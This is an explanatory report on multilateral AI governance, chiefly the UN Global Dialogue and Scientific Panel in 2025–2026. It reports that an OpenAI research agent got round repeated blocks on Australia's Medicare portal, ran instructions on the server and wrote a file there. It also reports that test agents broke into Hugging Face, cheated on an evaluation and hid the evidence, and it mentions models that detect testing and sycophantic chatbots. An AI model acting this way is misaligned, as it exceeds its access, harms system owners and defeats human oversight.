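# Multilateral forums for AI governance and how advocates build support for them

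## What a multilateral forum is and what it can do

Multilateral AI governance is the effort by several countries' governments to agree on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. They work through the United Nations, the G7 group of rich democracies, a series of AI summits, groups centered on the United States or China, and one treaty. Most of these forums took up AI in 2019 or later, and none of them can order a company to stop training a model.

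Governments use multilateral forums partly because companies in very few countries build the most capable AI systems, while the effects are felt everywhere. A government that regulates alone also worries that investment will move to a neighbour with looser rules, and this fear can influence ministers even without proof that firms would leave. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) warn in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, of a "race to the bottom" when a handful of firms and jurisdictions hold most of the computing power, data and skill.

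### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 researchers at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, set an AI agent to look into public spending on medicines. An agent is a model that browses, writes code and takes many steps without a person approving each one. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and got round repeated blocks there. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the events at a press conference in New York in September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). According to OpenAI, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. Neither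 the company nor the government has reported any sign that it reached patient records.

The delay in reporting the breach was worse than the damage. The breach took place on 18 June, before dawn on 19 June in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from documents released to the Australian parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

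Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might never have found the breach without that email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that the company had by then sent similar notices to more than 100 organisations worldwide.

Albanese used the national remedies he had. He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, set up a taskforce, and sought advice on whether anyone had broken Australian law. His government is also considering requiring companies to report AI incidents. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, went further, saying that companies that want to operate in Australia should have to follow Australian rules and give regular updates on their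 evaluations. Such requirements would work best for products sold in Australia. But the agent in the portal was an unreleased model from OpenAI's own research, and Australia has little say over how an American company tests its models at home. The government also does not want to scare the companies off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes it as keen for American AI firms to invest in Australian research while it weighs stricter oversight of them.

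So Albanese also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where he told other leaders that "we can only do it together", according to The Queenslander's *'Only do it together'* (2026). US President Donald Trump had rejected calls to rein in AI there that same week.

### Universal forums and clubs

A multilateral forum is a standing or recurring venue where governments of several countries discuss or decide matters under agreed rules. If Albanese had raised the breach with Washington alone, the talks would have been bilateral, meaning between two governments. Bilateral talks are often quicker and more private, but any resulting commitments cover at most two states, and an AI agent can enter a server in any country.

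Multilateral forums differ mainly in who can take part. A universal forum is open to every UN member state on equal terms. A club has few members, and they choose who joins. The G7 is the standard example. Camelli and de Mooij, who argue in favour of the UN, write that the G7 and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) can move faster on technical standards, while the UN has legitimacy because everyone belongs. The G7's seven governments can agree on a text over a weekend, but the other 186 UN members can fairly ask why it should concern them. This description holds whether or not one shares the authors' preference for the UN.

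A forum can be open to all states without all of them attending. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, wrote that all 193 UN member states attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, but the United Nations counts delegations from 163.

Companies, scientists and campaign groups also attend many of these meetings, which diplomats then call "multistakeholder". At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, heads of AI companies joined the leaders for a working lunch. Attending gives them influence, but only governments adopt the leaders' texts.

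### How a forum comes into being

A forum starts with a mandate, the text that creates it and sets out what it may do, for how long and by what procedure. The Global Dialogue is a convenient example because its documents are public.

UN member states promised the Dialogue in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation, but left nearly all the details open. Diplomats held consultations in January and February 2025, and the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gathered the results into an outline. States then negotiated over successive drafts. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) recorded a change in June that explicitly limited the scope to non-military AI. The limit remained in the final mandate, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities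 for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, so military AI is outside the Dialogue's remit. The UN Secretary-General still used the opening session to call for controls on autonomous weapons.

The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. For 2027 they are the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The co-chairs pick the main topics and write the summary, so they decide much of what outsiders will think the meeting concluded.

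The Assembly had already listed seven subjects for discussion, from safe and trustworthy systems to open-source software, and the organisers of the 2026 session grouped them into four clusters. Six months of consultations brought in more than 1,500 written submissions, which differed in their priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first (help with skills, computing power, data and institutions for countries that lack them), while most other groups put safety first.

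A forum that makes decisions also needs a decision rule. In the UN General Assembly, each state has one vote and a majority can adopt a text, though delegates often prefer to adopt texts without a vote, as they did with resolution 79/325. Many other bodies use a consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no member formally objects. This gives every member a veto, so drafts tend to be limited to what the most reluctant member will accept. The Dialogue avoids this problem because it makes no decisions, and Camelli and de Mooij call it a "non-negotiating format".

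The meeting produces an outcome document and some follow-up. In Geneva the document was a co-chairs' summary. For the follow-up, the Assembly instructed the co-chairs of the second session, due on 3 and 4 May 2027, to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priority areas. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue continues.

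### Six functions

People who disagree about whether a forum "works" are often thinking of different functions. A forum can serve six: convening, assessing evidence, setting standards, coordinating help, monitoring, and enforcing. Most AI forums serve the first two or three.

Convening means bringing the relevant people together on a known date. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the Geneva session drew more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. Such meetings are valuable to small states without an AI ministry or a lobbyist in California, but they guarantee only discussion.

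Assessing evidence means producing an account of the facts that governments with opposed interests can all use. The UN Scientific Panel, made up of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, writes one summary report a year for this purpose. The Assembly wanted the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies in the first report.

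A forum sets standards when its members agree on how developers or governments should behave. The G7 leaders did this at Évian when they called for age-appropriate AI systems for children and for safety measures to be designed in from the start. Even if a standard is voluntary, companies may adopt it, and a national parliament can turn it into law.

Coordinating help is rarer because it takes money. The Dialogue got no new funds from the UN's regular budget and relies on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff. Pax Silica, a US-led club to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, does have a fund. In July 2026 the US State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs. The money is for moving chips and minerals safely, so a ministry that needs trained engineers would have to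 look elsewhere for help.

Monitoring means checking what states or companies do, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when its inspectors visit nuclear sites. The closest equivalent in AI is the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, through which companies describe their own safety practices. The Medicare affair shows how far that falls short of inspection. OpenAI found the breach in its own records and is itself now searching about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No forum has the right to look at those records or the staff to read them.

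Enforcing a rule means penalising those who break it. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions when it finds a threat to peace, and the World Trade Organization can authorise a wronged member to retaliate with tariffs. No AI forum has a comparable power. The European Union can enforce its AI Act because its members have given it the power to make law for them, which no government has offered to a global AI forum.

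### From a chair's summary to a treaty

Diplomats can write down the same sentence about AI in texts of very different weight.

The chair's summary is the weakest kind of outcome. It records what the chairs heard, and no state signs it or takes on obligations under it. The Geneva co-chairs listed four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces: AI holds promise if societies weigh its risks and build capacity; divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, and children above all, need protection; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. It is hard to imagine a delegation objecting to any of these, but none had to agree to them. A year earlier, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summed up a separate Geneva meeting of the International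 Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Participants came from around 170 countries, but the statement represented only its two chairs.

A declaration goes further because governments sign it. In September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister initiated a declaration by more than 20 governments that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as worded in Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*. The commitment is non-binding, so a signatory that ignores it breaks no law but risks some embarrassment. The signatures still show which governments are willing to commit, and they give ministers a promise to cite at home.

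A General Assembly resolution carries the authority of the whole membership. It binds the UN's own institutions, but for states it is normally a recommendation. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly "establishes" the panel and the Dialogue, "requests" the Secretary-General to find candidates, and "requires" those candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. It only "encourages" states that are able to do so to give support, including travel money for participants from developing countries, and it does not require any government to change how it regulates AI.

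Only a treaty creates a legal duty for a state, and only if that state consents. After signing, a government must normally ratify the treaty, often with its parliament's approval, and the treaty enters into force only once enough states have ratified it. The parties must then carry it out, but whether they can check each other's compliance depends on the verification measures written into it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024.

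A treaty's main weakness is that states can stay out of it. The UN panel estimated that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, so a treaty on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) that neither country joined would fail to cover most of what it was meant to govern. That is presumably why Albanese has called on those two governments in particular to agree a pact modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

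A forum's decision can also have practical effects without being legally binding. Resolution 79/325 placed no duty on any state, but within eleven months it had led to a working panel, a report and a meeting of 163 delegations. A treaty can take longer than that to be ratified and become binding.

### The venues, 2019 to 2026

The table lists the main venues by the year each began, or took up AI, in its present form. The entries for the G7 and for everything from 2025 onwards are based on Tanner and colleagues, except for the UN's count of delegations.

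| Year | Venue | Members | Legal force | Main or latest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OECD | Member economies, plus others that adhere to its principles | Non-binding | AI Principles, revised in 2024 |
| 2019 | G20 | Large economies | Non-binding | AI Principles (2019), drawn from the OECD's |
| 2021 | UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency | Its member states | Non-binding | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) |
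| 2023 | G7, Hiroshima AI Process | Seven states and the EU | Non-binding | Évian declarations, including one on children online (June 2026) |
| 2023 | AI summits | Governments the host invites | Non-binding | Declarations, the first at Bletchley Park (2023) |
| 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify | Binding on parties | Treaty text, open for signature since September 2024 |
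| 2025 | UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members; 163 sent delegations | None | Co-chairs' summary of the July 2026 session |
| 2025 | UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Advisory | First report (July 2026) |
| 2025 | Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Non-binding | Joint statement by 35 states on AI opportunity (June 2026) |
| 2026 | AI for Good Global Commission (ITU) | About 44 national leaders, UN agency heads and executives | None | First meeting (July 2026) |
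| 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China | 29 signatories | Agreement founding an organisation | The founding agreement (July 2026) |

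## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue grew out of a complaint that most countries had no part in the first wave of AI diplomacy. In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a group of experts, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined which countries had joined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN. It found that seven countries were in all of them and 118, most of them in the global South, were in none.

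Nearly all of those 118 governments had endorsed principles on AI at the UN, but the sample left out a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. The governments had no seat in the forums where richer countries were writing their own principles. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year.

### The mandate

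States took up both ideas within days. On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, they adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider text on reforming international cooperation. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty. The last of its five objectives concerns AI, and the others include getting people online and the handling of data.

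Diplomats took another eleven months to turn the promise of a panel and a dialogue into a mandate. According to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, they had a first full draft on 19 March 2025. By 12 May they had reached a fifth reading, in which delegations work through the text together, and by mid-July they were on a fourth revision.

The exclusion of military AI widened between drafts. In the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Compact. By the fourth revision, dated 17 July, they covered the resolution itself and everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The boundary is unclear because armies are also interested in civilian models that can break into servers, and the resolution gives a chair no test for telling a civilian discussion from a military one.

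The UN General Assembly adopted its AI resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025, although any state could have demanded one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States demanded a recorded vote that same morning on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

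In the speeches that followed, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. Its delegate asked for robust capacity building and warned other states not to mistake the group's flexibility in the talks for a retreat from its priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the role companies, researchers and campaigners would have in the Dialogue.

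The Dialogue's stated purpose is development. The Assembly created it so that AI would help countries reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and close digital divides. Safe and trustworthy AI is the first subject listed for discussion, but all the listed subjects are meant to serve that purpose.

The Assembly also kept the Dialogue small. It meets once a year, half as often as the advisory body had proposed, for at most two days. Meetings take place alongside an existing UN conference and alternate between Geneva and New York. Any donor contributions to its borrowed staff and budget are made public.

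Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the design deliberately cautious and said its main challenges were lack of funding, US-China rivalry, and weak enforceability. The caution and weak enforceability are closely linked, because a forum with power over AI companies or their governments would probably not have passed without a vote.

### Preparing for Geneva

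The president of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025. The first co-chairs were two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative, a digital-rights body of companies, campaigners, investors and academics, interpreted the choice of two small states as an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums.

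Small states also have small missions. In his closing speech, Tammsaar thanked three staff members who had worked on the Dialogue for 249 days, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript. They would therefore have started around the end of October 2025.

Camelli and de Mooij warned in January 2026 that the Dialogue could become two days of scripted national statements. They wanted the co-chairs to plan the first two sessions as one process, using the months between them to deepen the discussion and consolidate whatever had gained support.

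From January, the co-chairs and their staff held thematic, regional and online consultations with governments and others. More than 500 of the roughly 1,500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, according to IT-Online, which carried the UN's announcement.

In the ranking of priorities, only governments put capacity building first, while most others chose safety. But respondents could choose up to four of the resolution's seven themes as priorities for urgent action, as the submission from the OECD (2026) shows. Many ministries may have chosen both capacity building and safety, so the ranking is weak evidence that governments would trade safety away. It was also not a poll, because respondents were self-selected.

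The two priorities also overlap for many governments. A country without engineers or computing power cannot test a model before a hospital buys it, and Tammsaar said at the close that many countries still lack the capacity to test, audit or oversee AI systems. But capacity building can also mean cheaper access to chatbots and data centres, which would not constrain the developers of frontier AI. We cannot tell from the ranking alone which kind of capacity building the governments had in mind.

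The co-chairs sorted the seven themes into four clusters. The United Nations matched each cluster to the resolution:

| Cluster | Themes from the resolution |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safety; making different countries' rules compatible |
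| Human rights | Rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

The grouping treats open models as a matter of access, but whether to release a very capable model for anyone to download is equally a question of safety.

Each cluster had its own co-chairs. Governments seeking one of these posts had to put forward a minister, a head of government or someone of similar rank. The organisers extended the deadline to 28 May, less than six weeks before the meeting.

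### The session of 6–7 July 2026

The first day opened with ceremony and an hour on the UN Scientific Panel's report. Governments then had two hours of plenary, and other participants had one hour. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the clusters on opportunities and on AI divides met at the same time that afternoon, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them. The clusters on safety and human rights followed on the second morning.

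According to Tanner and colleagues, Guterres used the opening to propose an AI Child Safety Pledge and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and to call for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The United States took part at the working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and growth. The EU asked for an independent scientific baseline.

The plenary resumed on the second afternoon, and the warning about scripted statements proved fair. Speakers continued through a list left over from the previous day. Germany's digital minister called for international cooperation to match the speed of AI. A Russian deputy minister complained that the makers of models and chips restrict access to them, and offered Russia's own models to partners. Romania's delegate welcomed the talks between "leading AI powers" and hoped they would deepen. The statements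 raised disagreements, including over export restrictions, but the format left no time to pursue them. In closing, López said she wished there had been more time to hear all the speakers.

More practical contributions came from people who told ministers about projects begun outside the Dialogue. A Senegalese researcher reported that centres of expertise from every region had drafted a framework for sharing skills, data and computing power, and that their network was about to start operating. The head of Current AI, a non-profit partnership of governments, philanthropies and companies, described a chatbot due for release that week. Its makers had assembled it from open components, using a Swiss model, Finnish computing power and Indian data.

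Attendance figures vary because people counted different things. CADE reported 163 delegations, a figure from the co-chairs' summary. Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 states, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. More people usually register than attend, and a country's participants may not include anyone from its government. By the summary's count, about five in six UN members sent a delegation.

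The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat and also run their own AI programmes. The ITU's AI for Good summit, organised with about 50 other UN bodies, opened in Geneva on 7 July and covered the testing of AI systems, deepfakes and energy demand. Its new AI for Good Global Commission first met there on 8 July. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had launched the commission with the ITU's secretary-general on 2 July. Its members include national leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, not oversight of those companies' products. UNESCO's main contribution is the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a non-binding text adopted by its member states in 2021 that opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The two agencies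 also lead a working group of UN bodies on AI, and in Geneva they and the UN Development Programme presented an improved public directory of UN projects. It listed 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 initiatives that involved more than one body.

### What the co-chairs concluded

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the session. It lists four areas of convergence: AI's promise, its divides, rights and children, and the need for cooperation. On AI's promise, the co-chairs wrote that countries must build capacity and "not access alone", which matches what many developing countries had asked for. On cooperation, the UN Innovation Network quotes them describing the UN as a "distinctive convening platform" for AI, a claim on behalf of the forum they had just chaired. None of the four areas includes a duty to test frontier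 models or to report incidents.

The co-chairs also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", a passage Joris de Mooij quotes in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Scope means what this governance should cover, and the military exclusion is the clearest example. The split in the submissions concerns priorities. Institutional form concerns whether the world needs a new body, a stronger UN role or only better links between existing forums. López leaned towards the last when she said the Dialogue's task was to connect other initiatives, not replace them.

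Participants can disagree widely on a topic described as an area of convergence, as they do on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns for EJIL: Talk!, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the written statement of the Group of 77 and China, or in those of Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes AI capacity building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, however, wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The paper concludes that a rights-based approach divides jurisdictions.

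Their evidence supports a weaker claim. Japan does not oppose human rights, so its silence may only mean that it used its few minutes for other topics. Uruguay is a member of the Group of 77, which suggests that a bloc's joint statement leaves out whatever its members could not agree on. Still, the Group of 77, which speaks for most UN members, left rights out of its statement. The co-chairs were able to include them in the summary because no state had to approve it.

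### The lowest common denominator

Critics expect a universal forum to agree only on what every participant will accept, for the same reason that a consensus rule weakens drafts. De Mooij supports the UN process but concedes much of this. He writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the Dialogue's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder.

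The co-chairs respond by pointing to the UN's universal membership. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* reports that many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue also value it for its legitimacy. This is a good argument for holding the meeting at the UN, but it does not answer the criticism, because even an entirely legitimate process can end in a text that changes nothing.

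The areas of convergence are bland because the co-chairs chose to hold back, not because of a veto, so they support the critics less than they seem to. De Mooij notes that keeping every member state on board took careful political work, including in the design of the clusters.

The G7's seven governments are richer and more alike than the UN's members, and are used to working together. Three weeks before Geneva, they too agreed most readily on protecting children. Their text was more specific and included coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. But the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima AI Process. The group's small size seems to have helped it agree on more detail about child protection, where agreement was easy, without making its members more willing to address harder subjects.

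Resolution 79/325 is better evidence for the critics, because it had to be acceptable to every state. Negotiators widened the military exclusion, kept the meetings short and provided no new money. But they also created a scientific panel whose members must disclose conflicts of interest. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) called the result a timely and substantive step at a time when consensus is hard to come by. Every state could agree to duties that fell on the UN itself and required little of governments.

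Not everyone would judge the Dialogue by agreement alone. In *The United Nations' role in international AI governance*, the Royal Society (Britain's academy of sciences) and the research programme Responsible AI UK argued that a UN forum should also give a platform to a diverse range of views. Geneva did fairly well by this standard. At a meeting of officials and experts that Tanner and colleagues summarised, more than one participant called Geneva the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape the direction of AI governance, though others found the discussion abstract.

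PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), published on the opening day, makes the more serious objection that the UN leaves the producers of frontier AI without oversight. Most of them are in the United States and China, and neither government seems willing to let an international body into its companies' laboratories. PassBlue answers that nuclear inspection looked just as impossible in 1953, four years before the International Atomic Energy Agency began work, until Washington and Moscow each decided it was better to see what the other was doing.

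The nuclear precedent gives some hope for inspection but less for the Dialogue. By PassBlue's own account, the nuclear agency became possible because two rivals changed their minds, and a yearly meeting of 163 delegations has few ways to bring about such a change. The criticism of universality is therefore strongest on binding rules for frontier developers and weaker on child protection and help for poorer countries, where a broad membership brings in the governments that would have to act.

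Ayalew and his co-authors reach a similar view from a different starting point. They think access to AI technology, together with each country's ability to set conditions on it, is the one recurring theme that could yield commitments at the UN. It fits the development mandate, and governments ranked it first. But the Dialogue has no money to pay for access, and the companies and states that control advanced chips can refuse to provide it.

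### The second cycle

The co-chairs for 2027, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, started work on 16 October 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, their session in New York in May will run back to back with a UN forum on science and technology for development. From their start date, they had about 200 days to prepare, about 50 fewer than Tammsaar's staff had worked.

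Williams and Cha also have a harder job than López and Tammsaar, who had to write down what they heard. The new co-chairs must bring governments to "common understandings", and the resolution does not define the term or say how governments would adopt such a text. Companies, scientists and campaigners may contribute, but the consultations are between governments. If the co-chairs proceed by consensus, as the UN did with the resolution, each government will have something close to a veto for the first time since the Dialogue began. That would test the criticism about the lowest common denominator.

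Governments are most likely to agree on a text about children, given how often the subject came up in Geneva. A text on human rights would require the Group of 77 to take a position, which its joint statement avoided doing. On safety, governments might agree on a list of risks but not on who should check for them. Tammsaar asked states to go further and bring "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" to New York instead of principles they had already stated.

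Guterres's term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, four months before the session. He made AI a personal cause. His child safety pledge and his target for data centres were proposals from his office with no basis in the Dialogue's mandate, so his successor is free to drop them. The participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarised named the change of leadership as one reason the way forward was unclear.

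The review of the Global Digital Compact follows the May session in New York. Tanner and colleagues place the two at the same time, but the resolution assigns the review to the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and de Mooij also gives September as the date. The four-month gap leaves time for further negotiation.

The Dialogue's future depends on that review. The resolution describes the meetings as annual, but it sets locations only for 2026 and 2027 and leaves the terms of reference to be settled afterwards. In practice, the Dialogue has a mandate for one more session. Hundreds of submissions asked for it to continue, which helps its case, but only governments will vote in September 2027.

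## Scientific panels that advise governments

Diplomats who meet to discuss AI often disagree about the facts before they get to policy. One delegation may think that AI agents will soon work unsupervised for days, while another thinks companies are exaggerating to impress investors. Neither can easily check, because the developers hold most of the test results. The United States and China can at least ask their own companies. Most other governments, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess frontier AI, so in negotiations they rely on what a company or a larger country has told them.

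A shared account of the evidence can narrow this gap. The UN Scientific Panel gives its findings to every member state at the same time, and Newsday quotes Guterres saying that this lets them all "engage on an equal footing". That claim is ambitious, since a ministry still needs someone who can read the findings and apply them at home.

The panel's job is to produce assessments, which set out what researchers know, how sure they are and where they disagree. A recommendation tells a government what to do, which also takes a judgement about costs and values. For example, a minister could accept the assessment that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous agents and still reject a recommendation that governments license them, perhaps because licensing would protect the largest companies from competition.

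### Forty members and a contested vote

The panel's full name is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 seats, according to IT-Online. After an independent review, Guterres submitted a nominee for each seat to the General Assembly. The nominees come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight are from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. The membership is gender balanced and includes all five UN regional groups.

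Nationality is only a rough guide to a member's perspective. Joëlle Barral, one of the Europeans, is an executive at Google DeepMind. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that governments on all sides wanted to protect the panel from the industry, and he doubts that they have succeeded.

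On 12 February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members for three years. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 member states did not record a vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The United States had asked for the recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US representative calling the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so that part of the objection does not fit it well. The broader objection,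 that AI is outside the UN's mandate, applies even if the panel's reports are harmless. Yet the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months earlier.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close ties to Russian institutions and helped run a large state-owned bank. China asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". Britain asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Most of the criticism that followed in July concerned these same issues.

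### The preliminary report

The members elected two co-chairs. One is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. The other is Maria Ressa, an investigative journalist from the Philippines who has won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel first met in March. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, then released a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened.

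The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. The length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that the companies choose to share. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes a good result harder to trust.

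This leads to what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make large decisions, but by the time the evidence is solid it may be too late to act. The panel thought the problem was most serious for agents, because existing oversight cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or aims.

Much of the report covers harm that is already happening. The panel linked sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It cited an estimate that people had manipulated images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South into sexualised deepfakes. It also described the effect on patients when developers neglect their language. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics"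 into "intravenous insecticides".

The benefits the panel found depended heavily on local institutions. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. This screening saved patients' sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. The panel used such cases to argue that access to AI is not enough without skills, data and working public services.

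The members were also fairly open about what they did not know. In jobs exposed to AI, employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel drew no firm conclusion about jobs, or about whether time saved on single tasks will lead to faster economic growth. It also could not say how much AI raises the risk that private groups will create a pandemic.

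### Declining to recommend policy

The panel's mandate already required it to be "non-prescriptive", but the co-chairs also defended the restriction on its merits. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, says the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including the many that do not build AI.

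The February vote helps explain the argument. China wants more capacity building, the United States wants the UN to leave the subject alone, and many campaigners want strict rules for developers. If the panel backed one of these positions, the others would have a reason to distrust its account of the facts. The drawback is that governments can use the report to support almost any policy, from stricter testing to cheaper access to models.

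The panel did not keep strictly to its own rule. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is a recommendation by any ordinary reading. It also suggested that a global fund for AI proposed by Guterres "may help", and called a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) said the report contained "options" as well as evidence. These suggestions are mild, but an American diplomat looking for overreach could cite them.

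### The first thematic brief

The report was soon out of date. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal cybersecurity test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel's annual report was not due until 2027, but its mandate also allows shorter briefs on single subjects, and it published the first on 21 September. In July it had planned briefs on subjects such as the environment and child safety, so it chose this topic in response to the disclosure.

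The brief separates ordinary mistakes from misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. Making a system more competent usually reduces mistakes but can worsen misalignment, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel as saying that the agents were "cheating" on an evaluation, a goal no developer had given them, and went to great lengths to hide the evidence. Several safeguards failed at once, including the isolation of the test network and the monitoring of the agents.

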